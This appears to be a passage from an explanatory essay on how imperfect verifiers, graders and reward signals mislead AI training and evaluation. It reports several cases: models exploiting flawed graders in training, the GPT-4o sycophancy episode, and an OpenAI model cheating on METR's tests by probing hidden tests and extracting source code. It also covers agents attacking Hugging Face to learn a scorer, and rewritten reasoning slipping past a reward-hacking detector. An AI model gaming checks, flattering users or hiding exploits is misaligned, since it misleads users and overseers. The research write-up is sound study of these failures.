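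The longer tests are also only a proxy for the user's standard. If they miss bugs too, the true precision is even lower. But some tasks don't specify what should happen in unusual cases, and a few programs failed the longer tests because they reported an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list, which a user might not have minded. The programs that passed only the original tests also followed requested naming and layout conventions less often than correct programs did, so they may be worse for a user in ways other than bugs.

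### Correct programs that fail

False negatives do little harm to a system that can keep sampling, but in a benchmark they cause correct answers to be scored as failures. SWE-bench gives a system a reported problem from a real software project and runs tests on the patch it proposes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set.

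The 59.4 per cent probably overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are likely to be most common among problems that models fail. The 16 per cent is a minimum, calculated as if the other 362 problems had no such faults. Models can still score above 84 per cent, because a patch can pass if it happens to match the details that the tests require. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that reproduces the original fix could match details missing from the problem description, so a high score on these problems may partly reflect memory. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind, were broken.

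Iyengar's analysis of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified shows how such faults can affect other research. Of the problems, 26 were solved by none of the systems, and 67 were each solved by fewer than 5 per cent of them. Iyengar treats the official results as correct and attributes the low solve rates to blind spots the systems share. OpenAI's audit suggests that the low rates are partly due to faulty tests.

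An audit that starts from failed programs mainly finds tests that are too strict, so finding tests that are too lenient requires starting from programs that passed, as Stroebl and colleagues did. This is easy for small programming tasks, because a computer can run a longer set of tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against both the few public tests and the full set, and found that wrong programs rarely passed the public tests. A patch to a large project is harder to audit this way, because someone has to work out what else it might have broken.

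False negatives also matter to a user whose system gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar examined a language model that reads a patch and estimates the probability that it is correct. Returning a patch only if this estimate reached 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved with one attempt from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the model rejected correct patches and the system had no others to return. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold did better than a lenient one, so the best threshold depends on how many attempts the system is allowed.

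### Asking more judges

Where no tests exist, a developer can ask language models to judge each answer. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight such judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1 per cent of the correct answers and 50.7 per cent of the wrong ones. If half the answers to a problem were correct, filtering them with such a judge would raise the share of correct answers only from 50 to 65 per cent.

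Judges in a majority vote can share mistakes, as can the members of an ensemble of reward models. Suppose every wrong answer has a 40 per cent chance of fooling a randomly chosen judge. A majority of nine independent verdicts then accepts only 27 per cent of wrong answers. Now suppose that half the wrong answers fool 80 per cent of judges and the other half fool nobody. One judge still accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers, but the majority accepts 49 per cent, because it accepts nearly all the answers that fool most judges.

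Voting also raises the share of correct answers accepted, so a rise in false positives doesn't by itself make it harmful. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision of accepted answers exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. On MATH-500, voting over nine verdicts multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.052 and that of correct answers by 1.026. The condition held on 61 per cent of individual problems, although average precision hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

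On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting worked much better. With voting, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 per cent more correct ones. The system's accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates had put the gain with 64 candidates at 10 points. It was too high because the averages don't show how the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

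Iyengar recommends settling such questions with a small labelled sample. The method uses the sample to model the generator's and verifier's errors, then chooses how many answers to draw, from which models, and how much checking to do. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, versions of the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Fixed rules such as "always use the strongest model" each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A developer still has to obtain correct labels for the sample, and should collect a new sample when the generator changes.

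### Choosing the highest score

Many systems return the highest-scoring answer instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Each threshold on the score gives a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f. Plotting t against f as the threshold falls gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which starts with both rates at zero because the threshold is too high for any answer to pass.

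The precision at a given threshold depends on t/f, the slope of the line from the start of the curve to the point for that threshold. As a system ranks more candidates, the winning score moves towards the top of the range. Iyengar proves that accuracy then approaches the precision among the highest scores, which depends on the slope at the very start of the curve. A verifier can separate correct from wrong answers well on average and still have a low slope there.

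For example, suppose a fifth of a model's answers are correct and a verifier gives each answer a low, high or very high score. It gives high scores to 89 per cent of correct answers and 8 per cent of wrong ones, and very high scores to 1 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Counting high and very high scores together gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 again. Returning the top-scoring answer is correct 20 per cent of the time with one candidate, 60 per cent with ten and 21 per cent with a hundred, falling towards 11 per cent as the number of candidates grows further. Picking at random among the answers with high or very high scores would be correct 69 per cent of the time, however many more candidates the system drew.

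In an early study of learned verifiers, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on model-written solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right. Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions to each problem, up to about 400, and then started to fall. They suggested that a wider search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

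Newer verifiers can do better, but not on every task. Iyengar tested a score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer from between 4 and 64 candidates gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy, compared with about 81 per cent for the judges. On GPQA, the same rule reached about 43 per cent, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single judge's verdict. The best-of-N results on GSM8K were also uneven across reward models.

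Scores have an advantage over tests because a developer can move the threshold. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of them. When each Llama model had its own threshold, set so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine. Most of the difference at the fixed threshold had come from the reward models giving higher scores to all of the large model's answers, correct and wrong.

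### Errors in scoring unfinished outputs

A perfect process verifier can save an enormous amount of computation. Botta and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes zeros and ones at random when only a string of zeros is acceptable. For a string of 20 digits, generating whole strings until one passes takes about 21 million calls to the generator on average. If a verifier rejects each wrong digit as it appears, 40 calls are enough. (This kind of filtering still doesn't reproduce the filtered target, as the derivations showed.)

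Trained process verifiers make errors, and these can build up over a long output. In the simplest case, if a verifier wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct steps and a single rejection discards a proof, only 36 per cent of correct 50-step proofs pass.

Errors can also build up when every final output is acceptable. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a generator that picks each letter at random from *a*, *b* and *c*. A rule forbids *c*, so the ideal output has equal chances of *a* and *b* at every position. If the process verifier overrates every partial text that ends in *a* by 10 per cent, steering by its scores raises the probability of *a* at each position from 0.5 to 1.1/2.1, or 0.524. In a text of 100 letters, this adds about two *a*'s to the expected 50, well within ordinary variation. In a text of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, almost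 five standard deviations, so the steered texts hardly overlap with the ones the generator should produce.

A late signal can be just as damaging. If a verifier's score reflects a token only after the generator has written the next one, the score can't help a system that only moves forward. It is still useful if the system can go back and revise, because it shows when the previous token was a bad choice.

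Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the generator add a token or delete the last one at each step. The weight for adding a token is the reference model's probability for that token times the verifier's score for the longer text. The weight for deleting is the verifier's score for the current text. If the verifier overrates a partial text, the weight for entering that text and the weight for deleting its last token rise by the same factor. These effects cancel in the long run, so the frequencies of finished texts depend only on the reference model and the verifier's scores for those texts.

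This removes the bias completely if the final check is exact and the errors in the intermediate scores stay within a fixed ratio. The number of steps per finished text grows roughly as the cube of its length, or as the square with a refinement. Straight-through generation needs a number of steps proportional to the length, so the remedy takes far more steps for long outputs. If the verifier is accurate only on average, or the final check is learned, the guarantee is only that the method rarely makes a typical good output much less probable than it should be.

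The tests so far are small. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function. VGB's outputs had a more accurate mix of lengths than those from straight-through steering (an error of 69.8 instead of 92.2 on the researchers' scale), but their mix of data types was no more accurate, and the number of distinct outputs hardly changed.

Botta and colleagues tried a simpler rule, which deletes a few tokens whenever the verifier predicts an error and replaces them with the generator's most probable choices. They first tested it on strings of brackets that have to balance. For beginnings that had led the model into mistakes, accuracy rose from 33 to 92 per cent when the system could go back four times, six tokens each time. When the task was to write test cases for Python functions, the share of requested cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0 to 71.4 per cent. With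 a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3 per cent, so the gain came from the verifier's judgement and not merely from rewriting.

### Combining two imperfect signals

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with a vote. The generator proposes a next step in its reasoning. One model estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and another estimates the probability Q that the generator will reach the right answer from there. The system accepts the step with probability (V · Q)^α, where a larger α means stricter selection. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, with better ones more likely to be picked. It generates five complete solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

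The table gives results for a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and verifiers with 7 billion. The average covers five problem sets. The verifiers had trained on problems like those in MATH, but not on problems like those in CommonsenseQA. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step and drops the rest.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | MATH (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | Tokens per problem |
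|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 76.5 | 46.6 | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by V | 59.4 | 80.5 | 49.8 | 14,791 |
| Beam search on V | 46.0 | 77.4 | 31.1 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on Q, then a vote | 60.7 | 79.0 | 49.5 | 12,639 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 54.5 | 15,179 |

Always keeping the highest-scoring steps was worse on average than writing one solution without a verifier. Beam search still helped on MATH, where the problems were similar to the verifier's training data. In smaller tests on science questions and olympiad problems, beam search on V got worse as the number of candidates grew beyond about three or five. This resembles the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw with finished solutions.

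The new method beat the best alternative by 2.4 points on average, but used an estimated 34 per cent more computation. On MATH, it beat the weighted vote by less than a point. It also had a higher average than any other method when α was set to 5 or 20, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best setting afterwards. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that an accepted step comes from the intended distribution if V and Q are exact. But the system reached five rejections in 46 per cent of steps at α = 1, and more often with stricter selection, so a large share of steps came from the approximate fallback rule instead.

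### Training on a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's errors have different effects in training, depending on how training uses its verdicts and whether the errors are random. If each verdict is wrong at random with fixed rates, a generator's average reward is

f + (t − f) · (probability of a correct output).

The generator with the most correct outputs still receives the highest average reward if the verifier accepts correct outputs at a higher rate, t, than incorrect ones, f. False positives and false negatives are then equally harmful, because each weakens the signal by reducing the gap t − f. A verifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0 has the same gap as one with t = 1 and f = 0.2.

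The balance changes if a developer uses the verifier to filter a dataset and then trains on whatever passes. For a given generator, the share of correct examples in the filtered dataset depends on the ratio t/f. If t = 0.8 and f = 0, every example is correct, but if t = 1, f = 0.2 and the generator is right 2 per cent of the time, only 9 per cent are. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits attempts to build training data from weak models' outputs, though they did not test it.

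Real verifiers' errors are mostly systematic. A test suite, for example, gives the same verdict every time it runs the same program. In the running example, where b and c are acceptable, a verifier that always rejects c gives a filtered target that returns only b, so the user gets correct outputs but less variety. If the verifier accepts c but also always accepts d, the filtered target returns d a sixth of the time, and a model trained without a penalty could end up returning only d without losing any reward. A systematic false negative can also leave a prompt with no accepted outputs, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

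False positives can also multiply during training. When a wrong output passes the verifier, the model learns to produce more like it, which raises f. False negatives don't multiply this way, because training moves the model away from outputs the verifier rejects.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied this process with a deliberately flawed grader. They trained language models on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. The test program had three weaknesses. One allowed a solution to pass by returning an object that tests as equal to anything. The researchers measured the true reward with a complete set of tests without these weaknesses, and did not use it in training.

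A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed grader rose to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 at about step 100, then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65 per cent of its solutions passed the flawed grader but failed nearly all of the complete tests.

At intervals, the researchers also asked the model whether each solution in a fixed set was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies. The model's judgements of correctness reached the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its predictions of the grader's verdict at step 47, and its explanations of how to exploit the grader at step 103. The model did not exploit the grader frequently until about step 164.

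This order is not very surprising, since a model can hardly exploit a grader on purpose before it can predict what the grader accepts. The forecasts are more informative. Among versions of the model that exploited the grader less than 5 per cent of the time, those with high scores on all three questions were exploiting it 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. Versions with low scores that already exploited it 15 to 30 per cent of the time reached only 25 per cent over the same period. The model's replies therefore predicted a rise in exploitation that was not evident from its current behaviour.

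When the researchers fixed two of the grader's three weaknesses at step 180, the model soon shifted to exploiting the third. When they switched to the complete tests, the rate of exploitation fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. But the model's answers about how to exploit the old grader hardly changed. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers restored the flawed grader, and frequent exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

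## Observations of systems in training and in use

Beigi and colleagues could tell when their model was exploiting the grader because they had built weaknesses into the grader and kept a complete set of tests. Nobody has such tests for a chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of people. Reports from real systems can show that failures happen outside experiments, but not how often, since companies choose what to disclose and investigators look hardest where something has already gone wrong. The reports also rarely isolate a cause, because developers usually change several things at once and don't repeat the training without one of the changes.

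### An update that early users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost any idea they proposed and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it withdrew the update because it had not intended this behaviour and saw possible risks to users' mental health and safety.

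OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data.

In its first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its fuller account of 2 May, it put more weight on the combination of changes. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory had made the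 problem worse in some cases.

These causes are OpenAI's inferences. Neither account gives the weights, how often the model flattered people, or a comparison of the update with a version trained without the new signal.

The explanation is at least plausible, because several changes together can have an effect that none has alone. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.05 more reward than a flattering one, the reference model finds them equally likely, and β is 0.01. The optimal model is then candid 99 per cent of the time. One change that raises the flattering reply's reward by 0.03 lowers this to 88 per cent, and two such changes together lower it to 27 per cent. A developer who tested each change separately would see a mostly candid model both times.

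OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which used fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

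The A/B test was a weak check on this failure. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also record what people like at the time.

If OpenAI is right about the causes, the main failure was in the link between r and A. When people rate flattery highly, even a scoring model v that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward it. A rating records someone's reaction on reading a reply, but that person's own standard may include whether the advice turns out well. The accounts don't rule out errors in v, because they don't explain how OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward. Some users may also have wanted the flattery, in which case the model met their standard but violated OpenAI's guidelines,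 which discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This is probably a better proxy than an immediate rating, but it takes longer to collect, and a satisfied user can still have received bad advice.

### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

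People who evaluate a finished system also rely on proxies. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

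METR detected a higher rate of cheating in one model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

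| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose that in ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, that task length is beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

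The three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated measure different things. Counting them as failures matches the standard of a user who wanted a working program, because an exploit that reveals hidden tests is of no use to that user. However, this may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the same tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes measures the ability to get a passing score by any means, which may interest someone studying security but is a poor measure of programming ability.

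Even the lowest estimate depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under all three rules. METR also believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats. The flawed test suites described earlier misclassify the programs that models submit, but here the evaluators knew what the model had done and still had to decide what to accept.

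METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

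In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The investigation covered only part of the episode, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to analyse the records. If METR is right, the agents had shifted much of their effort from the tasks to the scorer, which was a proxy for success at them.

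### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Flattery and cheating can be found in a single output, but finding a lack of variety requires comparing several. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. They compared the responses using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

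A model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Min-p, a sampling method its developers intended to increase variety, still produced a similarity above 0.8 in 61 per cent of pairs of responses.

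These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. For reference, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a more demanding comparison using responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They paired responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by asking a language model to label the texts.

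| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20 |
| Same request, different ideas (found by clustering) | 0.72 | 32 |
| Same request, all pairs under min-p | not given | 61 |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at about the same length. But pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the effect isn't entirely an artefact of the comparison. It also persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model to the same request.

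The evidence that different models resemble each other has a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if nothing in a response indicated which model wrote it. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 varied writers answering the same request.

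The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a metaphor about time, for which Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from their newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with some responses making several comparisons. In responses from 43 of the original models, the figures were 90.2 per cent for a river and 3.3 per cent for weaving. These results show one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no large second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

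Among the newer responses that used a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river. If five people each received one of these at random, all five would get a river 45 per cent of the time. Each person might be happy with it, but the repetition would matter to a teacher who had to read all five, or to one person who asked five times hoping for a choice. In terms of acceptability functions, each output can have a high score even when the set of five has a low one.

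Whether the models have missed their target depends on what that target is. If they should match how often people use each metaphor, a large share of river metaphors may be correct, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. If the user wants variety, the share is too high regardless of what other people would write. Neither study measured human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online contributors, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

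Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. Scores from language models, reward models and model judges tracked the average human rating less well among responses that were similar in quality, and among those that people disagreed about. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because when the human ratings in a group hardly differ, random error accounts for more of the remaining variation, and even a good score will correlate weakly with them. Arbitrary differences between the scores of equally good answers are one possible cause of lost diversity, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether these differences account for the similar responses.

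The two groups also disagree about remedies. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that solutions "are needed at the model training level", though another version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes training as part of a broader approach. To show that training isn't the only option, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways. One rewording, which told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, more than tripled one measure of the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied.

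The increase in the variety of ideas was less clear. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the responses that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers did not check whether the reworded requests produced good metaphors.

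### The prompt as a proxy for intent

Someone who wants an unusual metaphor may type only "Write a metaphor about time", so the system has to infer a standard that the prompt doesn't fully state. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user intends. The prompt leaves out requirements the user never thought to mention, constraints that seemed obvious, and alternatives the user had already rejected. An agent can follow the prompt's wording and still produce something the user would not have accepted. For example, an agent asked to maximise test coverage can write tests that run every line of a program without checking whether any result is correct.

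Belenky and colleagues argue that this is the same failure as reward hacking in training, with the prompt as the proxy and the user's intent as the true reward. The comparison is useful, but a prompt is closer to evidence about the acceptability function, since it doesn't score each output as a reward function does. A competent reader combines that evidence with general knowledge. Most programmers asked for faster code, for example, understand that it should still work.

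No reader can repair some of the loss, as when users type the same request for a biographical note but some want it formal and others want it playful. To satisfy all of them, a system would need to ask which they want, offer both versions or know something about the user.

The paper's experiment addresses the narrower problem of detecting when an agent has exploited the checker for a task. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of agents carrying out command-line tasks. Each record has three yes-or-no labels: whether the checker rewarded the agent, whether the agent earned that reward through an exploit, and whether the agent had been instructed to look for one. Belenky and colleagues trained a network with 14 million parameters to place each record on a sphere of radius 1, with records farther apart the more labels they differed on. The target distance was 2/3 for one differing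 label and 4/3 for two. A simple classifier then used a record's position to estimate the probability of an exploit.

The detector was tested on 690 records from held-out tasks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random exploit scores higher than a random clean record, and the share of exploits caught when the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean records.

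| What the detector reads | AUC | Exploits caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning, commands and results | 0.947 | 83 |
| The same detector with the reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9 |
| A new detector trained without the reasoning | 0.763 | 23 |

On a subset of 442 records, the detector caught 91 per cent of exploits at the same false-positive rate, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate very roughly that the detector costs between a thousand and a hundred thousand times less per record. That would make it practical to check every run of an agent, which is seldom practical with a large model.

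The detector relies mostly on what agents write about their work, and this text can be changed without changing what they do. Another model rewrote the reasoning from 30 detected exploits in neutral technical language, and the detector then missed seven of them. In a short artificial sequence, replacing one token raised the estimated probability of an exploit from 0.003 to 0.877. The records come from only three agent models.

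All the examples of exploits came from agents instructed to cheat, and a language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove explicit references to hacking. No such rewriting is reported for the clean records, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. An agent that takes a shortcut without being told to might also describe its work quite differently.

Exploits make up about a third of the records in this dataset but are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If a detector catches 83 per cent of exploits and flags 5 per cent of clean runs, a flag multiplies the odds that a run contains an exploit by about 17. If one run in a hundred contains an exploit, only about 14 per cent of the flagged runs will contain one. The labels record whether an agent exploited a checker, so a run that passes honestly but ignores something the user forgot to mention counts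 as clean.
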